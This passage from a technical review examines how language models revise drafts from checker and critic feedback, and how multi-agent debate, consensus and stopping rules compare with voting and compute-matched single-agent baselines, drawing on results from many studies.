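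| Model | Right direction, % | Error grew, % | Length unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before tuning | 30.7 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after tuning | 90.1 | 21.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 8B before tuning | 39.1 | 47.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3 8B after tuning | 47.4 | 14.2 | 49.8 |

After tuning, Qwen made the error worse less often than Llama did, but half of its edits left the length unchanged. In the full loop, Qwen solved only 9.6% of length tasks, while Llama solved 79.4%. Cautious editing helps when a loop may spoil a correct output, as in the benefit condition. It helps less here because the loop stops as soon as the checker finds a correct draft. A bad edit uses up a round, but a model that hardly changes its drafts may never produce a correct one.

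The untuned Llama's internal state seems to encode the error, but most of its edits don't correct it. A simple classifier reading that state just before the edit identified whether the text was too long or too short in 90% of cases, yet fewer than a third of the edits went in the right direction. In another test, copying some of the tuned model's layers into the untuned one raised the share of edits in the right direction from 25% to 81%, but the hybrid solved only 10 of 120 length tasks.

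The response curves predict edits in real runs only loosely, so they are more useful for diagnosing a reviser than for forecasting a run. Predictions from a model's own curve missed by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for one curve shared by all the models. For six of nine models, predicting no change would have been more accurate than using the model's own curve.

### Runs that repeat themselves

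A reviser that returns the same wrong text has reached a fixed point of the text, rather than a fixed point of accuracy like *p*\*. Jiang and colleagues count a run as ending in a fixed point if its last three drafts are identical character for character, and in a cycle if it repeats the same sequence of two to four drafts. With a target of 100 words, for example, a model might add seven words to a 97-word text, remove the same seven, and add them again.

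| How failed runs ended | Length, % | Lexical, % | Compositional, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 55.4 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Cycle | 13.6 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Some other repetition | 15.8 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| No repetition | 15.2 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Across all models, 84.8% of failed length runs repeated an earlier output, as did 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. These figures pool the runs, so the models that failed most often contribute the most to them.

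Models repeat failed drafts partly because of how they generate text. The 12 models that the team ran itself always chose the most likely next word, so the same prompt gives the same text. Once a model repeats a draft, the next prompt only adds another copy of that draft and the same complaint to the history.

Runs that repeated themselves were also less likely to succeed later. The team estimated the odds that 6,274 length runs still failing after four revisions would succeed in the next four. After adjustment for the model, the remaining error and earlier progress, the odds for a run that had only repeated itself were about 5% of those for a run that had never done so (95% interval, 1.7% to 13%). If a run without repetition had a 30% chance of success, a fully repetitive one would have about a 2% chance.

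This is an association, and avoiding repetition does not guarantee success. Granite 3.3 8B and Falcon-H1 7B often wrote a new wrong text each time. But repetition is easy to detect by comparing strings, so a loop could use it as a signal to stop or to hand the draft to another model. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal when two debating agents keep exchanging answers.

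### Removing the earlier dialogue

Jiang and colleagues tested whether removing old drafts helps a model stop repeating itself. They took length runs that had begun to repeat, 83 from Llama 3.1 8B and 120 from GLM-4 9B, and continued each one twice from the same draft with the same checker's report. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the report.

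Deleting the history raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. The edits also went in the right direction more often. Yet the number of runs that eventually succeeded rose only from 9 to 18 of 83 for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. Even Llama's larger gain is borderline, because one of the two statistical methods the team used does not rule out chance.

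A smaller test on 60 repeating GLM runs, with lexical and compositional tasks, varied how much of the history remained:

| History kept | Next draft was new, % | Eventually succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Last two drafts and reports | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Last draft and report | 51.7 | 3.3 |
| None | 66.7 | 5.0 |

After the change, the models wrote something new in two-thirds of the runs, but only three runs in 60 succeeded. The models still usually could not turn the report into the right edit.

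Deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse for three other models on lexical and compositional tasks. For Falcon-H1 on sentence endings, the share of new drafts fell by 61 points. Many of these runs began repeating at the first revision, when the model returned its initial draft. Deleting the history at that point recreates the prompt that produced the copy, and the model copied the draft again in 199 of 209 such cases. A loop that clears its history should therefore also make another change, such as sampling with more randomness or switching to another reviser.

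### Feedback written in sentences

Most critics report faults that have no exact measure, such as a missing step in an argument. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies the whole list. The models had five attempts, either with no feedback or with a list of the items they had failed.

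| Model | First attempt, % | Fifth attempt, no feedback, % | Fifth attempt, with feedback, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 but finished almost 20 points behind it, so here too the quality of a model's first draft is a poor predictor of how well it uses feedback.

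Two variations show why the models did so badly alone. In one, Lee and colleagues gave them the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. This raised Gemini's fifth-attempt score from 31.3% to 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 4.6% to 48.2%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the marker wanted, as with an incomplete request. In the other, the models received feedback on only half the items. They corrected those faults but still struggled with the rest, so a reviser is unlikely to correct what a critic misses.

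The scores with feedback may overstate the models' ability. The checklists come largely from reference answers, so a failed item can reveal part of the solution. The marker is also a language model, and it uses the same items that the reviser has just read.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models detailed feedback without revealing the answer. They provided GPT-4.1 mini with the correct answer, plus a full solution where one existed, and had it explain what was wrong with each failed attempt. A filter removed the final answer from its comments. In one example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The model solving the problem subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56, and GPT-4.1 mini's feedback is to subtract it from the 35 left after the first loss.

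Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried nine sets of problems with up to ten rounds of feedback. The models revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which the models levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all of the valid feedback. The best models fell short of that score by 15 to 25 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to eight problems.

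Detailed feedback still helped much more than telling a model only that its answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final AIME score by 27 points, to 73.3%. But most of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never fixed, from 63% to 100% across four sets of problems, occurred because it failed to apply clear and accurate feedback. Another model labeled these errors, and its labels agreed with human ones 96% of the time. Poor feedback accounted for most of the other errors.

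On multiple-choice questions, the models often chose the same one or two options again, even after being told that those options were wrong. On a question with four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent repeats by sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already been rejected. This raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target on every set of problems.

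Confidence partly predicted the resistance, as models were harder to correct on questions where their repeated answers all meant the same thing. In more than 95% of cases, models said they understood the feedback and would change their answer, so a reviser's acceptance of a criticism is weak evidence that the next draft will incorporate it. All these models are now old, and the near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on text constraints suggest that newer ones may resist less.

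### Wrong drafts left in view

A reviser usually reads the draft it has to replace, and that draft can lead it to repeat the same error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, though they tested the proprietary models only on competition mathematics. The models attempted each problem from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to verify them first. The wrong solutions were plausible because they came from capable models. The figures show the percentage of correct answers without a wrong draft and with one.

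| Model | AIME 2025 | Questions about short programs | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 → 90.4 | | |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 → 81.7 | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 → 55.3 | 89.2 → 81.0 | 77.3 → 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 → 31.3 | 75.8 → 54.9 | 78.5 → 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 18.8 | 61.3 → 42.4 | 78.3 → 41.6 |

The strongest models lost little when given a wrong draft. On four mathematics competitions, a wrong draft never lowered GPT-5's score by more than about six points. The AIME results cover only 13 problems, but the open models show the same pattern on the larger sets. The team kept only problems that capable models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a fresh attempt had a reasonable chance on all of them.

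The Game of 24 illustrates the pull. With the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, a natural first attempt is 5 × 5 − 5 + 1, which makes 21. A model that reads this draft may keep the product 5 × 5 and rearrange the rest, but no expression that starts with this product makes 24. The solution is 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5), which has a different structure.

Cheng and colleagues measured this resemblance by turning each expression into a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The distance between two trees is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Answers written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch were.

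Even when the model was told that the draft was wrong, accuracy still fell on every task except a set of general-knowledge questions. When the models identified the error without being told, the Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than when they started from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy declined from round to round, although a majority vote over independent answers improved as the number of answers grew.

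Cleaning up the draft helped more than labelling it. In one method, the model plans a solution from scratch, then keeps only the steps of the old draft that seem correct and useful. On the science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B from 16.9% with the raw draft to 43.7%, slightly below the 47.0% it scored with no draft. The method at least doubles the computation.

The team also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

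Whether to revise a failed draft or start over depends on which is more likely to succeed. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired about 29% of its failed first drafts in one revision, while a fresh draft would have succeeded at most about 5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B did better on AIME problems when it wasn't shown the wrong draft, but the draft came with no specific criticism.

Mol-Debate's proposers always start over, so a rejected molecule cannot bias them towards the same error. This also prevents them from making a small repair to a nearly correct molecule, such as swapping the two groups on isovanillin.

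## Agreement between agents and when to stop

When no checker can confirm an output, a multi-agent loop usually stops once the agents agree. Their agreement is good evidence that the output is right only if reading one another's answers makes them more accurate, since they may also converge on a wrong answer.

Suppose four of seven agents have the right answer, and in each round every agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. The group will eventually agree, but it will agree on the right answer in only four out of seven runs (57%), the same as the share of agents that started with it. A majority vote before any copying would be right every time.

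### Debate as an urn

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. Each agent has a certain amount of belief in every possible answer, which works like coloured balls in an urn. If *α*ₖ is the number of balls for answer *k*, the agent gives that answer with probability:

P(*k*) = *α*ₖ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ

Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters and then draws its answer from them, but the chance of any one answer is the same. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has read, including its own. If *c*ₜ counts those answers, the update is:

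*α*ₜ = *α*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ

Take three copies of a model that all read one another. Each starts with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so each is right with probability 2/3. One round can go four ways:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Balls afterwards (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 2, 4 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 3, 3 | 50.0% |
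| 2 | 44.4% | 4, 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 5, 1 | 83.3% |

The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is 66.7%, the same as at the start. Discussion moves some groups toward the right answer and others away from it, and the two effects cancel.

This holds more generally. Suppose an agent has *S* balls and belief *p* in the right answer, and reads *n* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*. On average, *np* of those answers are right, so its expected new belief is:

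(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

This result is Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem, named for a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The theorem assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this assumption, as does a single agent that rereads only its own answers, so the theorem also yields a prediction about self-refinement.

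The assumption can fail when agents read different answers, for example if they form a line and each reads only its neighbours. It also fails if some agents are better than others. In either case, the theorem no longer guarantees that each agent's belief stays level, but this gives no reason to expect improvement. If all agents read one another and have the same number of balls, the weaker ones improve, the stronger ones get worse, and the average stays the same.

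The theorem is about the accuracy of individual agents, and a vote among them can get worse even when that accuracy stays the same. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 74.1% of the time, but a vote after one exchange is right 72.4%. A vote works best when the voters make independent mistakes, and after the exchange they all have the same balls. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that a vote without debate usually does at least as well as debate.

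They tested the theorem on debates among five copies of a small model, and average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. But neutrality seems to hold more as an average across tasks than for each task. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time alone, but its groups were right only 67% of the time after five rounds. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73% to 85%.

### Confidence, variety and outside evidence

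The urn model gives every answer the same weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let agents state their confidence and add more balls for confident answers. They prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. The same three agents show how much depends on that condition:

| Balls added for each answer | Expected belief after one round |
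|---|---|
| One for any answer | 66.7% |
| Two if right, one if wrong | 73.6% |
| One if right, two if wrong | 59.2% |

Untrained models' stated confidence only weakly tracks whether they are right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that confidence rose by 5.5 points during debates that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points during those that ended with a wrong one. In the final round, it averaged 93 out of 100 when the answer was right and 89 when it was wrong, a gap too small for agents to use in deciding whom to believe.

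Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train models to state suitable confidence and take other agents' confidence into account. They also tried to make the first answers more varied by sampling ten and starting the debate from the set of five with the most distinct answers. The figures are average accuracy across six sets of questions, with five agents and five rounds.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, % | Llama 3.1 8B, % |
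|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied first answers, trained to revise but without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Comparing the last two rows, the confidence training was worth two points for Qwen and about one for Llama.

The benefit of variety is harder to explain. Selecting for variety raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, partly because the method sampled twice as many answers. But it can also discard right answers. If eight of the ten samples are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the most varied five include only three right answers, while a random five would include four on average. Under the urn model, that would lower the expected result. Zhu and colleagues'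 proof that variety helps excludes such cases by assuming that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success.

Accuracy rose anyway, which suggests that the agents do more than count answers. In ordinary debates, though, variety correlated only weakly with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama), explaining less than 1% of the variance.

Outside evidence can also break the neutrality, because it doesn't come from the agents' own beliefs. Pitre and colleagues gave agents a retrieval tool on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and the share of debates that failed fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly improve results.

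Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the program froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the right answer, but a test suite or chemistry toolkit could protect the parts of an output it can confirm.

### When one good answer can win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, give a more optimistic account. They assume that each agent is unsure which "concept", or interpretation, lies behind a task. When it reads the answers *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, it updates its belief in each concept *θ* by Bayes' rule:

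P(*θ* | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ₙ) ∝ P(*θ*) × P(*x* | *θ*) × Πⱼ P(*z*ⱼ | *θ*)

Here *x* is the task, and the last term is the product of how well each answer fits the concept. An answer can therefore count for much more than one vote. Suppose six answers each fit a wrong concept twice as well as the right one, and a seventh fits the right concept twice as well as the wrong one. Together they favour the wrong concept by 32 to 1. If the seventh answer is a clear counterexample that fits the right concept 100 times as well, they favour the right concept by 100 to 64.

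Hu and colleagues prove that a group with at least one answer that best fits the true concept is more likely to be right in the next round than a group without one. They also prove that, under further assumptions, the final answer is right more often than a majority vote on the first answers. The first result compares two different groups, so it does not show that either improves. The second assumes that the group begins with a good answer and that the answers are independent once the concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate independence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and after the first round they have all read the same messages.

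Their experimental results are mixed too. With seven copies of a model judging answers, debate beat the first vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Groups also quickly became unanimous. On one benchmark, most had either seven right answers or none by the second round. The urn model doesn't predict this, because the agents' beliefs in it usually settle somewhere in between and they go on giving different answers. The simple copying model fits this result better.

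Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible. They say debate neither helps nor hurts among symmetrical agents, but helps when something breaks the symmetry, most simply the presence of a right answer. But in the urn example, 26 of every 27 groups start with at least one right answer, and expected belief still does not change. The theories differ mainly in whether agents count answers or weigh the reasons for them. Grounded critique should therefore help more than additional opinions, because a reason such as a failed test or a counted atom can outweigh a majority.

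Groups of unequal models show that exchange can be better than neutral. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured accuracy before and after models read other agents' reasoning:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, % | DeepSeek-R1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 88 → 96 | 98 → 98 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43 → 79 | 62 → 63 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3 → 54 | 70 → 72 |

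In the urn model, the stronger agent should have lost accuracy as the weaker one gained it. DeepSeek-R1 lost none, because it hardly changed its answers. This protected it from bad advice, but it probably ignored some good advice too. Llama's rise to 79% on MMLU suggests that the group had right answers to many of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, yet DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer in 100.

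### From fixed answers to structured outputs

All these models assume a list of possible answers that agents can repeat exactly. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their model to open-ended tasks by grouping similar outputs and counting the groups. A system could group molecules by their canonical form. It could also group programs by their results on the same inputs, though less reliably.

A bigger difference is that agents can write an output nobody has proposed. Suppose one program sorts customers correctly but crashes on a missing date, while another handles missing dates but sorts in the wrong order. Neither is right, so the urn contains no ball for the right answer, but a reviser could combine them into a correct program or break the parts that work. The two-rate model of repairs and damage describes this better. In that model, accuracy moves towards one fixed point, while in the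 urn model expected accuracy stays where it began.

The martingale theorem is therefore most relevant when agents choose among finished candidates and read one another's choices. Even then, the set of candidates can change during the debate, as when Mol-Debate adds a new batch after a rewrite.

Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and the best agent's score barely changed over three rounds. The score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it would miss many improvements.

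The closest evidence on data tables comes from *MADIAVE* (2025), a system whose agents infer product attributes that the listing doesn't state, such as the shape of a pendant. The agents often agreed after one or two rounds of debate, sometimes on the wrong value.

### Groups that cannot settle

Agents can also fail to agree when no answer is more correct than another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents play a game. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on any one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

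In 600 runs without any hostile agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs reached the limit without agreement, and few groups settled on an invalid number. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention that some agents might be hostile, and in 59.1% when it did.

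A fixed rule, such as "take the lowest starting number", would have settled the game in one round. The agents therefore had all the information they needed but lacked a way to break ties. The same problem can arise in a loop for structured outputs when several outputs meet the request equally well, such as two good layouts for a picture. Having a program pick one would take less computation than more debate.

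In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a filter from the theory of distributed computing to help agents agree. They ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama 3.2 3B and a varying number of hostile agents, which tried to prevent agreement. Classical theory shows that some procedure can guarantee agreement if fewer than a third of all agents are hostile. The prompted agents often failed to agree even when the hostile share was well below a third.

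The filter removes the highest and lowest proposed numbers before each honest agent sees them, taking as many from each end as there are hostile agents. With the filter, agreement rose to about 100%. It also helped when there were no hostile agents. All ten runs succeeded when it removed six numbers from each end, compared with six of ten without it. Removing that many leaves so few numbers that the agents have little to disagree about.

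This filter would be hard to use in a critique loop because molecules and programs have no highest and lowest value, so a designer would need another way to identify outliers. More importantly, the outlier may be right. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13, and the right answer is 13. Removing one number from each end discards the 13 and leaves only 17. The hostile agents in Anand and Pappas's game were also easy to remove because they did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes.

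### Premature agreement and oscillation

To study how debates fail on more realistic tasks, Pitre and colleagues collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Each debate had three, five or seven agents, running open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The tasks came from eight datasets that covered finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, as well as combining facts and writing code. A language model labelled what went wrong in each debate and could assign more than one label.

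| Failure | Debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong interpretation after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Agreed too early, without checking | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Kept switching between answers or splits | 834 | 26.0% |

On the six datasets without code, models labelled 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones as showing premature agreement. For oscillation, the figures were 29% and 14%. But the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not told the outcome. This may have widened the gap for premature agreement, because it is easier to call an agreement premature when you know it was wrong.

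A smaller test in the same study avoids this problem. It paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions, without showing the labelling model which were correct. The model found premature agreement in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Premature agreement is therefore a poor sign that a particular answer is wrong, although it does mean the agents have not tested that answer.

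The timing of agreement is more informative. When agents agreed in the first round, before reading one another's answers, they were right 82% of the time. Debates that needed more rounds ended with the right answer 46% of the time. Much of this gap arises because agents agree sooner on easier questions, but independent agreement is also better evidence in principle, because no agent could have copied another.

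Larger groups were less likely to adopt a correct answer held by a minority. When the first majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, groups of three ended up right about 41% of the time, and groups of seven only about 12%. If agents copied each other at random, a lone correct agent's answer would win one time in three in a group of three and one time in seven (14%) in a group of seven. The groups of seven seem to have done slightly worse than that, even though some of their correct minorities had more than one member.

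Other figures from the study are more favourable to debate. On five of the six datasets without code, the final answer was right more often than the first majority. On general knowledge the share rose from 54% to 66%, while on ethics it fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. These groups usually mixed strong and weak models, and some had tools, so neither the symmetry assumption nor the lack of new evidence applied. Some of the gains also look too large because agents answered "unknown" in the first round, as in medicine, where the first majority was right only 7% of the time.

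Debates about code failed differently from debates on other tasks. Edge cases caused trouble in 28% of the failed debates on LiveCodeBench, compared with 3% elsewhere, and failed attempts to repair a computation appeared in 37%, compared with 12%. The agents could not see the hidden tests, so for programs, giving them something to run would probably help more than getting them to disagree for longer.

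### Choosing when to stop

A stopping rule can end a loop too early, while the output is still wrong, or too late, after it has wasted computation and perhaps damaged a good output. The common rules risk different errors:

| Rule | Stops when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | The limit is reached | Cuts hard tasks short and keeps revising easy ones |
| Consensus threshold | Enough agents choose the same output | Accepts a shared mistake or a temporary majority |
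| Swapped answers | Two agents have exchanged positions | Ends without a winner |
| Lasting agreement | The same output keeps its support for several rounds | Takes longer and still accepts a stable mistake |
| Checker's pass | The output passes every test | Accepts a valid output that does not fit the intent |

A fixed limit on the number of rounds works poorly when tasks vary in difficulty. In Ruan and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, agents needed an average of 2.0 rounds to agree on grade-school mathematics but 4.1 on competition problems. A limit is still useful as a fallback, since some groups never agree.

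A consensus threshold adapts to the task, but its result depends on when the program checks for agreement. In the example with answers 17, 17 and 13, a simple majority rule stops at once and returns 17. If the program first checked one round later, after the first agent had found its mistake, the answers would be 13, 17 and 13, and the same rule would return 13. Requiring unanimity would avoid the early error here, but it would also let one agent prolong the debate by keeping its answer. Mol-Debate's consensus score has both problems, since two critics can stop the loop by making the same mistake, and one extra choice by either critic keeps it running.

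HCP-MAD checks whether two agents have swapped answers. If one moves from 17 to 13 while the other moves from 13 to 17, each has persuaded the other, and another round may reverse the swap. Stopping at that point saves computation, but the system still needs another way to choose between the answers. The rule also does not detect longer cycles among three or more agents, and it may end a debate that was about to settle.

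Ruan and colleagues' system, Aegean, returns an answer once enough agents have supported it for a set number of rounds, and it cancels any agents still working. Cancelling them saves a lot of time because the slowest model in a round of competition problems took 371 seconds on average, while the fastest took 6. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster than other multi-agent systems, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

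Requiring agreement to last filters out temporary majorities only if the agents keep reconsidering their answers. Agents that reached unanimity by copying one another will give the same answer in every later round, just as a single reviser can return the same wrong draft. Aegean's guarantee that its answers never get worse also depends on the strong assumption that an agent can match the best solution it reads. DeepSeek-R1 did not change its answers on MMLU, which is evidence against that assumption.

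*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a classical statistical test to decide when to stop a debate. After each round, a judge scores how far the agents have converged, and the program adds up the evidence for and against useful convergence until one side crosses a boundary or the rounds run out. If the designer allows a 5% chance of each kind of error, the evidence has to reach odds of about 19 to 1. With scores that favour convergence by 4 to 1 in every round, this takes three rounds (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, but agents that agreed in one round will probably agree in the next, so the test may count the same agreement three times.

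Hu and colleagues stop a debate when the distribution of right answers across groups hardly changes for two rounds in a row. This ended debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten. But their method counts how many agents are right, so it needs tasks with known answers. A designer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a fixed limit on rounds, but not to decide when to stop a debate about a new molecule.

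Yoa and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by not starting a debate. One agent answers alone, and the system consults others, one at a time, only while the model's probabilities show that it is unsure about some part of its answer. This used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The rule suits short answers better than programs because it depends on the least certain token, which in a long program may be an arbitrary variable name.

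Stopping when a checker passes the output is the only one of these rules that tests the output itself. It works well when the tests cover the intent, as with an exact word count. When they don't, the loop may stop too soon, as it would with isovanillin. For such outputs, it is better to also require approval from a judge with no memory of earlier rounds.

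## Debate compared with the same computation spent on one agent

Three agents that debate for three rounds make nine model calls. Comparing them with a single model that answers once attributes to debate any improvement that eight more calls would have produced without discussion. A compute-matched comparison avoids this by letting the single model use as much computation as the debate.

Studies of code often lack a single-agent baseline given the same computation. *A-ProS* (2026) describes a system in which several models give feedback on competition programs. Three rounds of feedback raised its results by 74% to 174% over the first attempt, but this compares four tries with one. If each independent try had a 20% chance of success and a judge could recognise a correct program, four tries would succeed 59% of the time, an increase of 195% without feedback. Tries at the same problem tend to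 fail together, so the real increase from extra tries alone would be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

### Counting the tokens

Giving the debate and the single agent nine calls each still doesn't equalize their computation, because agents in a debate also have to read one another's answers. Suppose the prompt and each answer are 400 tokens long, and that in the second and third rounds each of three agents reads the other two agents' latest answers.

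| What the debate uses | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Nine prompts and nine answers | 7,200 |
| Reading other agents' answers (2 rounds × 3 agents × 2 answers × 400) | 4,800 |
| Total | 12,000 |

An independent answer takes 800 tokens, so this debate costs as much as 15 independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general formula for *K* agents and *T* rounds:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

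*k* is the number of independent answers that together use as many tokens as the debate, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call (0.5 in the example). For programs, *r* is often closer to 1, because a short request can produce a long program. At *r* = 0.95, the same debate uses as many tokens as about 20 independent answers.

This accounting covers six resources: tokens, thinking tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. Few studies can match all six, but they don't always need to. To show that debate helps, a study must give the baseline at least as much of the chosen resource as debate uses. It can show that debate doesn't help by finding a baseline that does equally well with the same amount or less.

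The accounting then splits debate's lead over a single answer into two parts. Let *f* be the best accuracy that agents could reach with the same resources if none of them read another's output:

*p*_debate − *p*_single = (*f* − *p*_single) + (*p*_debate − *f*)

The first bracket is the computation effect, and the second is the coordination effect. Nobody can measure *f* exactly, because there may be a better way to use the resources, so the best baseline tested has to serve as the estimate.

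In Choi and colleagues' results, averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The vote used the agents' answers from before they read one another's, so the exchange added computation and lowered accuracy by about three points. Debate still beat the single answer because voting alone had gained almost eight points.

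### Rereading nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies had compared their systems with both a single answer and several samples. In those five, the multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it did not beat the samples. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were large enough to distinguish from noise.

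The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. The stronger baselines explain only part of this deficit, because the systems also averaged 3.2 points below a single answer. In the two studies that enforced a shared budget, the deficit was 1.2 points.

The selection of studies also affects these averages. Six of the nine set out to question multi-agent systems, and one study supplied over a third of the configurations. Papers that introduce a method can instead be biased in its favor. One method led its baselines by 8.9 points in its own paper and trailed them by 2.4 points in a later audit. The reanalysis is good evidence that the choice of baseline matters, but weak evidence about how often debate helps.

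Some of the audited systems were also poorly designed. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin et al., 2026) studied systems with automatically generated structures. These did worse than self-consistency (a majority vote over independent answers from one model) and cost up to ten times as much. Systems designed by experts did better than the automatically generated ones.

### Votes and revisions without an exchange

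In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a larger test of ordinary debate, with 23 open-weight models and 100 problems per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers, so both methods used the same number of answers.

| Task | One answer, % | Debate, % | Vote among nine, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
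| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

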